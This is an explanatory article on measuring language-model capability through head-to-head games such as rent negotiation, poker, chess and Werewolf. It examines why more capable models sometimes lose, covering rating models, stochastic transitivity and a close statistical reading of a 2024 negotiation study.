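# When stronger language models lose to weaker ones in games, and what this means for measuring capability

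## How language models are matched against each other in games

Developers and outside evaluators generally measure what a language model can do either by giving it a fixed test, such as a set of exam questions with known answers, or by having it play a game against another model and recording which does better. The games used include negotiation, poker, chess and the party game Werewolf. In some games the more capable model does not reliably win, although evaluators who infer capability from the results usually assume that it will.

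Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, had pairs of models negotiate a monthly rent as landlord and tenant. The rent could be any multiple of $100 from $500 to $1,500. At $500 the tenant scored 10 points and the landlord none, and each further $100 moved one point from the tenant to the landlord. If they didn't agree within ten rounds, both scored zero. When OpenAI's GPT-4 played its predecessor GPT-3.5 in this and similar games of division, GPT-3.5 averaged 57% of the points when they reached a deal. On the rent scale, that is about $70 a month better than an even split at $1,000.

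GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at nearly everything else. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-3.5 around the 10th. GPT-4 correctly answered 86.4% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 academic and professional subjects, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. It also solved 67.0% of a set of Python programming tasks, compared with 48.1%. GPT-3.5 did better on a few tests, such as the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, where it scored 36 points out of 150 and GPT-4 scored 30.

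### Why evaluators use games

Fixed tests become saturated over time. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score observed so far. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error to get a ratio R. They then computed the index exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, meaning the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

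That count depends heavily on how the error bars were calculated. Akhtar and colleagues deliberately widened them by treating a test of n questions as if it had only √n. When they used the full n, more than four in five benchmarks moved to a different one of the five saturation bands, although the ordering of the benchmarks changed little. They also found no sign that keeping test questions secret slows saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, which is too few to settle the question.

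Test questions also leak into training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from public code repositories, was for a time a standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt to get memorized answers from three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or word-for-word details of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test because a higher score might only reflect more exposure to the test in training.

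A game has no answer key to leak, and it gets harder as models improve because much of its difficulty comes from the opponent. Davidson and colleagues made this argument for negotiation. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a standing platform that the data company Kaggle has since built on the same idea. The paper reports chess, poker and Werewolf tournaments among leading models from five companies, scored by wins, losses and chips, with no human or model judge.

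Memorised material can still affect the results. When the chess-playing models could choose their openings, they all favoured the Sicilian Defence, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a second tournament that started each game from one of 20 popular openings. The ranking hardly changed, which is decent evidence that recall of one opening did not decide the games.

Games can also separate models that score close together on fixed tests. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) had 18 models set each other programming puzzles. The top five models' scores spanned 29% of the full range in the puzzle duels, but only 7% of the range on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

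The drawback of measuring models with games such as poker is that the result depends on both players. A benchmark score, such as GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU, would be the same whoever else took the test.

### Matches, payoffs and the table of pairs

The player in such a game is an agent, which consists of a language model and the prompt and software through which it plays. The prompt can matter a good deal. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues consulted professional poker players on their prompt, in which they instruct the model to maximise its expected winnings. Without that instruction, a model might reasonably play to protect its chips or to entertain.

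A match is one complete contest, and a payoff is the number of points an agent receives from it. In the rent game, a deal at $1,200 gives the landlord 7 points and the tenant 3. The landlord's agent has the higher payoff, so it has a head-to-head win. An agent also has a head-to-head win if it has the higher average payoff over many matches against one opponent. Because one seat may be better than the other, careful evaluators swap them. Davidson and colleagues had every agent play both landlord and tenant, sometimes opening the bargaining and sometimes responding. In Kaggle's chess tournament, each agent played white in 20 of its 40 games against each opponent. In poker, the organisers dealt every sequence of hands twice, swapping the seats the second time.

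The agents that take part in an evaluation form its pool. If every member meets every other, the results fill a table with one cell for each pair. These are six cells from the two-player poker tournament that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran, showing the percentage of matches that the agent in the row won against the agent in the column:

| | GPT-5.2 | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
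| **o3** | 42 | | |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 40 | 50 | |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 42 | 48 | 59 |

Apart from draws, the other half of the table mirrors this one. GPT-5.2 came out ahead against all three opponents shown here and all nine in the full tournament.

Counting wins and adding up payoffs can lead to different assessments of the same agent. xAI's Grok 4 finished third of ten by chips won but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its total came from large margins against a few opponents, including GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches.

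Every result in the table comes from cross-play, in which different models play each other. Self-play, in which a model plays a copy of itself, cannot rank models, because a model that plays both sides of the rent game against its copy averages exactly 5 points per completed deal. Only the share of negotiations that end in a deal can vary.

Self-play can also be used to check whether a game's rules favour one side. In Werewolf, two secret werewolves try to outlast six villagers, who vote each day on whom to expel. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested the rules by having Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats. The villagers won 73.4% of 500 games under the standard rules and 56.7% under a revised set.

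Davidson and colleagues point out that self-play can mispredict how well a model will do against unfamiliar opponents, in either direction. It overestimates a cooperative model that others would take advantage of, and underestimates a model that does poorly against its own copy but would beat weaker models.

### Zero-sum and general-sum games

Chess and two-player poker are zero-sum, which means that whatever one side gains, the other loses. In such a game, doing well means doing better than the opponent.

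In a general-sum game, the total payoff depends on how the two sides play, so both can gain or both can end with nothing. Negotiation is one example. Davidson and colleagues class a negotiation over rent alone as zero-sum, and it comes close, because any deal divides the same 10 points. But if the two sides fail to agree, both get zero, so they share an interest in reaching a deal.

The two sides have more common interest when they negotiate over more issues. One of the other issues in the study is the length of the lease, from 6 to 36 months. Both sides score more for a longer lease, so they only have to discover that they want the same thing. They can also make trades when they weight the issues differently. Suppose rent makes up 80% of the landlord's score and subletting rights 20%, and the tenant's weights are the reverse. If they split both issues down the middle, each gets half of the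 possible points. If the landlord gets its way on rent and the tenant on subletting, each gets 80%.

In a general-sum game, an agent can beat its opponents and still score poorly. For example, a landlord's agent that refuses any rent below $1,200 might close half its negotiations at that price and reach no deal in the rest, scoring nothing. It wins every completed deal by 7 points to 3 but averages only 3.5 points per negotiation. An agent that always settles at $1,000 never beats its opponent but averages 5. Which agent is the better negotiator depends on whether the evaluator counts wins or points.

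### From a table to a rating

A table for 18 agents has 153 pairs in it, and most readers want a league table. Evaluators therefore usually reduce the results to a rating, a single number per agent from which they can predict every pairing. The standard formula gives the probability that agent i beats agent j from their ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

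Chess players call these numbers Elo ratings. The statistical model behind them is older. Zermelo published it in a 1928 paper about chess, and Bradley and Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). In Bradley and Terry's version, each agent has a positive strength π, and i beats j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Writing π as 10^(R/400) gives the formula above.

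For an agent rated 100 points above its opponent, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, so the agent's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or about 64%. With a gap of 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the chance is 1/1.1, or about 91%. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so the evaluator has to set one agent's rating at an arbitrary value. Henniger and Poesia set Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1000, while the Kaggle chess ratings set the weakest player at zero.

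Evaluators commonly find the ratings in one of two ways. An evaluator who has the whole table of results can choose the ratings that make those results most probable, counting a draw as half a win for each side. Or the evaluator can adjust the ratings after every game, in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. With a multiplier of 20, a favourite with a 64% chance of winning gains 7.2 points if it wins and drops 12.8 if it loses. If it does win 64% of the time, the gains and losses cancel on average and its rating stays roughly stable.

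The formula assumes a single order of strength. Each model's rating is one number, so if A is rated above B and B above C, the formula must make A the favourite against C. It also fixes A's odds of beating C, which equal A's odds against B multiplied by B's odds against C. In the poker table, Claude Opus 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 59% of matches and Sonnet broke even with o3, so the formula predicts that Opus would also beat o3 in 59% of matches, but it won only 48%. Each figure is based on at most 200 sessions of 100 hands, so the mismatch is under two standard errors and may well be luck. If the mismatch were real, no set of ratings could reproduce all three results.

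In the extreme case, results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. If all pairs meet equally often, the best-fitting ratings are equal and predict a 50% chance of winning for each agent in every match. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that when results do not fit a single scale, the ratings can also depend on who plays whom.

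### Why "stronger" needs a measure from outside the game

To claim that a stronger agent lost to a weaker one, an evaluator needs a measure of strength other than the match result. If the winner is stronger by definition, a stronger agent can never lose. Ranking agents by their ratings in the same game makes upsets possible, but an upset then shows only that one pairing departed from the agent's usual results in that game. For the upset to be informative about capability, the evaluator needs a measure from outside the game, such as other benchmarks or a general leaderboard.

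In the poker tournament, GPT-5 mini finished last of the ten models by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished eighth. Gemini was much stronger at chess. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rated it at 1325 and GPT-5 mini at 525, a gap that implies Gemini would win about 99% of the time.

Henniger and Poesia compared the ratings from their puzzle duels with public scores on five benchmarks and found rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.84, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Models with higher duel ratings mostly scored higher on the benchmarks too, with some large exceptions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 36.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-written questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 9.7%. But Haiku's duel rating was 275 points higher, which implies that it would win about 83% of matches between the two. One likely reason is that a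 model forfeits a point when it sets a puzzle and gets its own answer wrong, which Gemini 3 Flash did in 51.2% of the puzzles it set.

Most measures of a model's strength from outside the games are fixed tests, which saturate and leak into training data. These tests can also rank the same models differently. This hardly matters for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, because GPT-4 leads on almost any test, but it matters a great deal for closely matched models. In the scores that Henniger and Poesia collected, Claude Opus 4.8 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 65.4% to 46.7% on a software engineering test but trails it on the other four benchmarks, so which of the two counts as stronger depends on the test used.

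## Dominance, monotonicity and transitivity defined

"The stronger agent wins" can mean several things, even when evaluators agree on an outside measure of capability. In the strictest sense, called strict dominance of agents, the more capable agent wins every match against the less capable one. A leading chess program dominates a beginner in this sense, but few pairs of language models come close. GPT-5.2 came out ahead against every opponent in the Kaggle poker tournament but still lost many individual matches.

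Most evaluations need only a weaker assumption, probabilistic monotonicity: against any fixed opponent, an agent's chance of winning never falls as its capability rises. Write P(A, B) for the probability that A beats B, counting a draw as half a win. If A is more capable than B, monotonicity requires that

$$P(A, C) \ge P(B, C) \quad \text{for every opponent } C.$$

The opponent C can be a copy of B. If the players swap seats, B wins half its matches against its own copy, so A must win at least half of its matches against B, the weaker agent. A must also do at least as well as B against every other member of the pool.

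The nearest established term to "probabilistic monotonicity", which is not itself standard, comes from research on training game-playing programs. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) calls a game monotonic if every agent v has a rating f(v) and the result of v against w is an increasing function of f(v) − f(w). Monotonicity then holds when agents are ranked by f. But f can be any function that fits the results, so it need not agree with any separate measure of capability.

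Papers also define "transitive" differently. *Open-ended Learning* uses it only for games in which the result equals the difference in ratings, while *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) calls a game fully transitive if it contains no cycles.

### Dominant strategies and why skill need not decide a match

Game theorists use "dominant" for strategies, not for players. A strictly dominant strategy gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the opponent does. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma in *Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence* (Insa Cabrera, 2016), two players each choose to stay silent or to betray the other. If the opponent stays silent, a player gets 1 for betraying and 0.33 for staying silent. If the opponent betrays, the player gets −0.33 for betraying and −1 for staying silent. Betrayal is therefore strictly dominant in a single round, and a player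 can work this out from the rules without knowing anything about the opponent.

An agent can use a dominant strategy without being a dominant agent. If two agents both betray, they tie, even if one is much more capable. A dominant strategy also maximises a player's own payoff, even when the opponent earns more. Suppose a player has two actions. Whatever the opponent does, the first earns the player 2 points and the opponent 3, and the second earns the player 1 and the opponent 0. The first action is strictly dominant, but a player who uses it loses every match.

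Many games have no such action. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the best choice depends on what the opponent shows. A skilled player can win more often by spotting patterns in the opponent's choices. But a player who chooses at random breaks even on average against everyone, including, as Insa Cabrera points out, very intelligent opponents. A far more capable agent therefore has no advantage against a random player, and if its choices follow a pattern, it will lose to a simpler agent whose choices happen to exploit that pattern.

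The rent negotiation also has no dominant action. A landlord's agent should hold out for $1,300 against a tenant who will eventually pay it, but settle for less against one who would walk away. When no action is dominant, the result depends on both an agent's general skill and how well its habits suit the particular opponent, so the more skilled agent may not win.

### Weak and strong transitivity

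Monotonicity compares agents with an outside measure. Transitivity concerns only whether their results against each other are consistent. Psychologists and economists developed the definitions to study how consistently people choose between options, and they carry over directly to matches. Say that A tends to beat B if P(A, B) is more than ½. Suppose that A tends to beat B, and that B tends to beat C. Then:

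- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A tends to beat C, so P(A, C) > ½.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beats C at least as often as in either of the other pairings, so P(A, C) ≥ max{P(A, B), P(B, C)}.

If monotonicity holds in some order of the agents, the strong form follows in a few lines. Suppose again that A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C. A must stand above B in the order, because if it stood below, P(A, B) could be no higher than P(B, B), which is ½. For the same reason, B stands above C. Now compare the agents against a common opponent:

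$$P(A, C) \ge P(B, C) \quad \text{since A stands above B and both face C}$$

$$P(C, A) \le P(B, A) \quad \text{since C stands below B and both face A}$$

Subtracting each side of the second line from 1 gives P(A, C) ≥ P(A, B). A therefore beats C at least as often as B beats C, and at least as often as A beats B, which is the strong form of transitivity.

Aldous and Kolesnik (2018) prove in *To stay discovered* that the two properties are equivalent, because they could not find a published proof of this apparently well-known fact. Pairs that are exactly even need separate treatment. Probabilistic monotonicity is therefore strong stochastic transitivity plus the requirement that the agents are ordered by capability. An evaluator can check strong stochastic transitivity from the table of results alone, but needs an outside measure to check the order.

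The Bradley-Terry formula, which underlies Elo ratings, implies both forms of transitivity. For a fixed opponent j, the predicted chance that i wins rises with i's rating, so monotonicity holds when players are ordered by rating, and the strong form follows. The strong form implies the weak one, because the larger of two probabilities above ½ is also above ½. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that the Thurstone model, the other classic way of turning comparisons into scores, also satisfies the strong form.

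Predicting the result of each pairing from one rating per agent therefore assumes strong transitivity. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), an evaluation of language-model agents in games, uses this method to compute a win probability for each pair of models. The gap between the top and bottom ratings on its leaderboards ranges from 317 to 1,648 points, depending on the game. By the standard formula, the bottom model would beat the top one in about 14% of matches in the game with the narrowest gap, and in about one match in 13,000 in the game with the widest. The second figure is strict dominance for practical purposes.

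### A failure without a cycle

Suppose A beats B in 60% of matches and B beats C in 70%. The conditions require very different results when A plays C. The table includes moderate stochastic transitivity, an intermediate form in which P(A, C) must be at least the smaller of the other two probabilities.

| Assumption | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | More than 50% |
| Moderate transitivity | At least 60% |
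| Strong transitivity | At least 70% |
| Bradley-Terry formula | 77.8% exactly |

The last figure comes from multiplying the odds. A's odds against B are 1.5 and B's odds against C are about 2.33, so A's odds against C should be 3.5.

Now suppose that A beats C in 55% of matches. There is no cycle, because A beats both B and C, and B beats C. The weak form of transitivity holds, but the moderate and strong forms fail. Monotonicity also fails under every possible order, because only the order A, B, C fits the head-to-head results, yet B beats C more often (70%) than A does (55%). An evaluator who used C as the standard opponent for every new model would rank B above A, although A beats B head to head.

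Ratings would hide part of the problem. If every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry ratings rank the agents A, B, C, which looks right. But they predict that A beats B 52% of the time, B beats C 62% and A beats C 63%. Each prediction is about eight percentage points off the actual win rate.

The strong form also matters for estimating win probabilities from limited data. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports that under strong transitivity, the best achievable error in estimating win probabilities among n items shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, but that the moderate and weak forms do not permit meaningful estimation. The example shows why. An evaluator who knows only that the weak form holds can infer from the first two results only that A's chance against C is between 50% and 100%.

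### A cycle without skill or psychology

Weak transitivity itself fails when results form a cycle. It is tempting to explain a cycle among language models by their psychology, such as one model's talent for bluffing another. But cycles can arise between objects that have no skill, memory or knowledge of their opponents. The statistician Bradley Efron designed four six-sided dice:

- Die A has four faces showing 4 and two showing 0.
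- Die B shows 3 on every face.
- Die C has two faces showing 6 and four showing 2.
- Die D has three faces showing 5 and three showing 1.

Two players each roll a different die, and the higher number wins. Each die beats the next one in the list two times in three, and the last beats the first just as often.

| Pairing | How the first die wins | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | A rolls 4 | 2/3 |
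| B beats C | C rolls 2 | 2/3 |
| C beats D | C rolls 6, or C rolls 2 and D rolls 1 | 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3 |
| D beats A | D rolls 5, or D rolls 1 and A rolls 0 | 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3 |

The cycle depends on counting wins and ignoring margins. The average roll is about 2.7 for A, 3 for B and D, and 3.3 for C. These averages put the dice in a consistent order with C highest, yet C loses to B two times in three. This happens because B always rolls 3, while C usually rolls slightly less and occasionally much more. Counting wins and counting margins also gave different results for Grok 4 in the poker tournament.

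If every die plays every other equally often, their overall win rates all fall between 48% and 52%. A league table would show four nearly equal competitors, although each has an opponent that beats it two times in three. A player who chooses second can always pick the die that beats the first player's. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) warns more generally that if transitivity fails, the results of rating models can be hard to interpret.

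Real competitors can also form systematic cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons, according to *Models for Paired Comparison Data*. For example, one negotiating agent might be best at refusing bad offers, another at spotting useful trades and a third at applying pressure, and the quality that matters could change from one pairing to the next. Some researchers therefore model a result as a difference in skill plus a term specific to the pairing, as *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) does.

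### Upsets, reversals, different rankings and cycles

"The stronger model lost" can describe any of four findings, which contradict different assumptions.

| Finding | Strict dominance | Monotonicity in capability | Weak transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single upset | Fails | May hold | May hold |
| A reversal between two agents | Fails | Fails | May hold |
| A consistent ranking that departs from capability | Fails | Fails | Holds |
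| A cycle | Fails | Fails | Fails |

An upset is a match that the less capable agent wins. A single upset refutes only strict dominance. An agent with a 64% chance of winning should lose about 36 of every 100 matches, and an evaluator who saw no upsets over a long series would have reason to doubt the 64% estimate.

A reversal occurs when the less capable agent would win more than half of its matches against the more capable one over the long run. Monotonicity rules this out. GPT-5 mini's winning record in poker against Gemini 3 Pro Preview is a reversal if capability is measured by chess, at which Gemini was much stronger. Any reversal will include upsets, but upsets can also occur without one. Testing transitivity requires three agents, so a reversal between two cannot show whether it holds.

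A pool can also have a consistent ranking that differs from the order of capability. Suppose A is the most capable of three agents and C the least, but C beats B 70% of the time, B beats A 70% and C beats A 85%. Strong transitivity holds, and one set of ratings predicts all three pairings almost perfectly. The game reliably measures something, perhaps stubbornness, but not the capability the evaluator had in mind. Such a ranking always contains at least one reversal, but finding one reversal is not enough to tell whether the pool has a consistent ranking or a cycle.

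A cycle is the only one of the four that an evaluator can identify without an outside measure of capability. It also implies a reversal under every measure that ranks the agents without ties. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and each winner were the more capable agent, then A would be more capable than itself. Changing the benchmark therefore cannot remove a cycle, although it can make an isolated reversal disappear, as it might for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose ranking depends on the test.

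These statements are about true probabilities, but a short tournament can produce an apparent cycle by luck. In the Kaggle poker results, o3 narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5, which beat Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet and o3 were even, so a few more wins for Sonnet against o3 would have created an apparent cycle.

Monotonicity can also fail without any reversal or cycle. In the earlier example, A beat C only 55% of the time. If A is the most capable agent and C the least, the more capable agent wins more often than it loses in every pairing, but A still does worse than B against C.

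### Checking whether a test can order agents

In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) proposed a way to check a game for these problems before using it to rank agents. They wanted to measure social intelligence, defined as expected performance in settings that contain other agents. A useful test should give different agents different results, but they observed that this is not enough to rank them. Three agents can get clearly different results even if the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

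Their first measure, strict total grading, looks at agents three at a time. A trio scores 1 if some arrangement exists in which the first agent gets a lower expected payoff than the second when they meet, the second gets less than the third, and the first gets less than the third. Otherwise it scores 0. In the simplest case, a two-player game with equal weights and no advantage to either seat, the measure is an average over trios:

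$$\text{strict total grading} = \frac{\text{trios that have a strict order}}{\text{all trios}}$$

The full definition also averages over seats and, in larger games, over the other agents. Partial grading, the second measure, replaces "lower than" with "no higher than", so ties no longer count as failures. In the simplest case, a trio then fails only if it forms a cycle. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

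Efron's dice show how the two differ. Besides the four pairings in the table, C beats A five times in nine, and B and D are even. If a win pays 1 point and a loss 0, the four possible trios come out as follows:

| Trio | Results | Strict total grading | Partial grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, D | A beats B, D beats A, B and D are even | 0 | 1 |
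| A, C, D | C beats D, D beats A, C beats A | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, D | B beats C, C beats D, B and D are even | 0 | 1 |

Strict total grading is therefore 0.25 and partial grading 0.75. If the payoff is the number on the die, expected payoffs follow the average rolls, and the two measures rise to 0.5 and 1. Whether the dice form a cycle or a consistent order thus depends on how the evaluator scores them. A partial grading of 0.75 is also less impressive than it sounds, because if a coin flip decided each pairing, a quarter of trios would form cycles on average.

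Grading depends on the agents as well as the game. Insa Cabrera found that in matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma, both measures can take any value from 0 to 1, depending on which agents the evaluator compares. This is true even though the prisoner's dilemma has a dominant action, because agents may not choose it and can treat different opponents differently over repeated rounds. A high score for one pool of models therefore does not guarantee a high score for another.

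Whether a good test must grade agents consistently depends on what the evaluator wants from it. An evaluator who wants readers to infer from a single published ranking who would beat whom needs at least a high partial grading. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a circular problem in which the difficulty of a test with other agents depends on how intelligent they are, so the evaluator has to know their intelligence before measuring anyone else's. A consistent order helps with this problem too. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out that with a meaningful rating, the evaluator can make a test harder by picking highly rated agents as opponents.

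But a test can be useful without a consistent order, and the proposal calls a strict total order "unrealistic for many environments". An evaluator can still report each agent's average result against a stated set of opponents, or publish the results for every pair. If agents have several qualities that matter against different opponents, cycles are part of what the test should measure, and an evaluator who discarded every game with cycles would lose that information.

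High grading also has limits. The trio with results of 60%, 70% and 55% gets the maximum score on both measures if a win scores 1 point and a loss 0, although strong transitivity fails and no ratings can reproduce its results. A pool whose ranking is the exact reverse of its capability also gets the maximum score. Grading checks consistency, but whether a game measures capability is a question of validity, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds*, call validity the most important property of a cognitive test.

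## The 2024 negotiation study in which GPT-4 lost to weaker models

The claim that the most capable language models sometimes lose to weaker ones goes back to the rent negotiations that Davidson and colleagues ran. They wrote in their January 2024 preprint that the most powerful models "do not always 'win'", and in the version they presented later that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that even the most powerful models "sometimes lose to weaker opponents". A single loss to a weaker model is enough to make either statement true. They also concluded that GPT-4 "underperformed in negotiation outcomes", a claim about its usual results that needs much more evidence.

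### How the negotiations worked

Five models took part in cross-play: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's Chat-Bison and Cohere's Command. To qualify, a model had to reach at least one deal in ten negotiations with a copy of itself. Meta's LLaMA 2 models failed because they lost track of which side they were on.

GPT-4 was the strongest of the five by outside measures. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) rated GPT-4 at 1227, GPT-3.5 at 1130 and Chat-Bison at 1038. A table from about six weeks later, hosted by Hugging Face (2023), rated GPT-4 at 1206, Claude 2 at 1135 and GPT-3.5 at 1122.

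Each agent advised either the landlord or the tenant and saw only its own payoff table. On every turn it wrote a private note planning its strategy and listing the terms it would accept, then a public message to the other side. The prompt limited notes and messages to 64 words each. When there were two issues, the agents scored nothing unless they settled both within the ten rounds. The researchers averaged each agent's results over both sides and both starting positions.

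The study used at least 25 negotiations per model for each result, but only about 15 for GPT-4 because it was expensive to run. The published data, *LAMEN Negotiation Transcripts* (2023), contain 942 self-play and 1,984 cross-play negotiations. The cross-play negotiations average about 200 for each of the ten pairings, spread over several kinds of game.

Davidson and colleagues call an issue distributive if the two sides want opposite things, as with the rent, and compatible if they want the same thing, as with the length of the lease. A game is integrative if the sides weight its two issues differently, which makes trades possible. A game is competitive if all its issues are distributive and no such trades are possible, and cooperative otherwise.

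In an example from the preprint, the landlord asks for $1,500 and the tenant counters with $1,100. The landlord then offers to allow three days of subletting a year if the tenant pays $1,300, and the tenant accepts. The rent gives the landlord 8 points out of 10 and the tenant 2, and the subletting terms give them 7 and 3. If both sides weight the issues equally, the landlord gets 75% of its maximum and the tenant 25%.

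The researchers used two measures of whether agents had reached a deal. They recorded a soft agreement if both agents' private notes listed the same acceptable terms, and a hard agreement if both also wrote "We agree on all issues" in a public message. Soft agreements include cases in which the notes matched but the agents never formally closed the deal. Hard agreements exclude these cases, but depend partly on whether a model produces a set phrase. The main results use soft agreements. A later benchmark, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), avoids both problems by having agents submit binding offers separately from their messages.

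### Results in the competitive games

In the competitive games that ended in a soft agreement, GPT-3.5's share was 57% and GPT-4's was 43%, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. This puts GPT-3.5 only about 1.2 standard errors above an even split. If the two models were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

The table gives all ten pairings. Each share belongs to the agent named first, and the gap is that share's distance from 50% in standard errors. A negative gap means the second agent took more.

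| Pairing | Share, soft agreements | Gap | Share, hard agreements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 v Command | 68% ± 8 | 2.3 | 77% ± 7 | 3.9 |
| Claude 2 v GPT-4 | 53% ± 2 | 1.5 | 45% ± 3 | −1.7 |
| Claude 2 v Chat-Bison | 55% ± 4 | 1.3 | 54%, no error given | – |
| GPT-3.5 v GPT-4 | 57% ± 6 | 1.2 | 58% ± 5 | 1.6 |
| Command v Chat-Bison | 54% ± 5 | 0.8 | 47% ± 13 | −0.2 |
| Claude 2 v Command | 52% ± 4 | 0.5 | 46% ± 5 | −0.8 |
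| GPT-4 v Chat-Bison | 53% ± 7 | 0.4 | 55% ± 4 | 1.3 |
| Command v GPT-4 | 51% ± 3 | 0.3 | 49% ± 6 | −0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 v Chat-Bison | 50% ± 5 | 0.0 | 43% ± 8 | −0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 v Claude 2 | 50% ± 6 | 0.0 | 48% ± 10 | −0.2 |

Only GPT-3.5's lead over Command exceeds two standard errors. In soft agreements the lead is 2.3 standard errors, which could be luck, because among ten evenly matched pairings at least one would show a gap that large about one time in five. The lead of 3.9 standard errors in hard agreements is much more difficult to attribute to chance. But GPT-3.5 beating Command is a reversal only if Command was the more capable model, and the study provides no evidence that it was.

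GPT-4 scored lower than three of its four opponents when soft agreements were counted, but none of those deficits exceeds 1.5 standard errors. When only hard agreements were counted, it scored higher than every opponent except GPT-3.5. Its share of the points against Claude 2 rose from 47% to 55%, turning a narrow loss into a narrow win. The winner changes between the two measures in four of the ten pairings. GPT-3.5's lead over GPT-4 is about the same by both measures, but this is weak confirmation because every hard agreement is also a soft one.

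The average across opponents is stronger evidence against GPT-4. In competitive games with one issue, GPT-3.5 averaged 61% of the points in its deals, with a standard error of 5, and GPT-4 averaged 46%, with a standard error of 2. If we treat these averages as independent, they differ by about 2.8 standard errors. With two issues, GPT-3.5 averaged 52% and GPT-4 averaged 49%, a difference well within the margin of error.

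Much of GPT-3.5's advantage came from its games against Command. Over all the competitive games, GPT-3.5 took 68% from Command, while GPT-4 took only 49%. Against Chat-Bison and Claude 2, both models averaged 50%. GPT-3.5 took 50% from each, while GPT-4 took 53% from Chat-Bison and 47% from Claude 2. GPT-3.5 may also have done somewhat better than GPT-4 when the two played each other.

The published standard errors may also be unreliable. In self-play with one distributive issue, Chat-Bison's agreement rate was 0.35, with a reported standard error of 0.00. Twenty-five independent negotiations would give an error of about 0.10. In another game, its agreement rate and standard error were both 0.19, which happens when only one of a few groups contains any deals. The researchers probably calculated the errors from a handful of group averages instead of from individual negotiations. If so, each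 error is a rough estimate, and a gap of two standard errors is weaker evidence of a real difference than usual.

### Agreed-only and total payoff

All the shares so far are agreed-only payoffs, which exclude negotiations that ended without a deal. Davidson and colleagues also report total payoffs, which count those negotiations as zero. A post about the study by EPFL (2024), the Swiss university where most of the researchers worked, explains why both measures matter. A very agreeable model can do well on total payoff by closing many mediocre deals, while a tough negotiator can get better terms but reach fewer deals.

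The next table gives each model's payoffs as percentages of the maximum, averaged over its four opponents. The first figure in each cell is the agreed-only payoff and the second is the total payoff.

| | One issue, competitive | One issue, cooperative | Two issues, competitive | Two issues, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61 / 34 | 80 / 52 | 52 / 19 | 61 / 26 |
| GPT-4 | 46 / 27 | 87 / 43 | 49 / 22 | 62 / 21 |
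| Claude 2 | 52 / 29 | 78 / 44 | 52 / 24 | 55 / 25 |
| Command | 45 / 23 | 80 / 44 | 47 / 21 | 56 / 23 |
| Chat-Bison | 45 / 22 | 81 / 50 | 49 / 16 | 57 / 21 |

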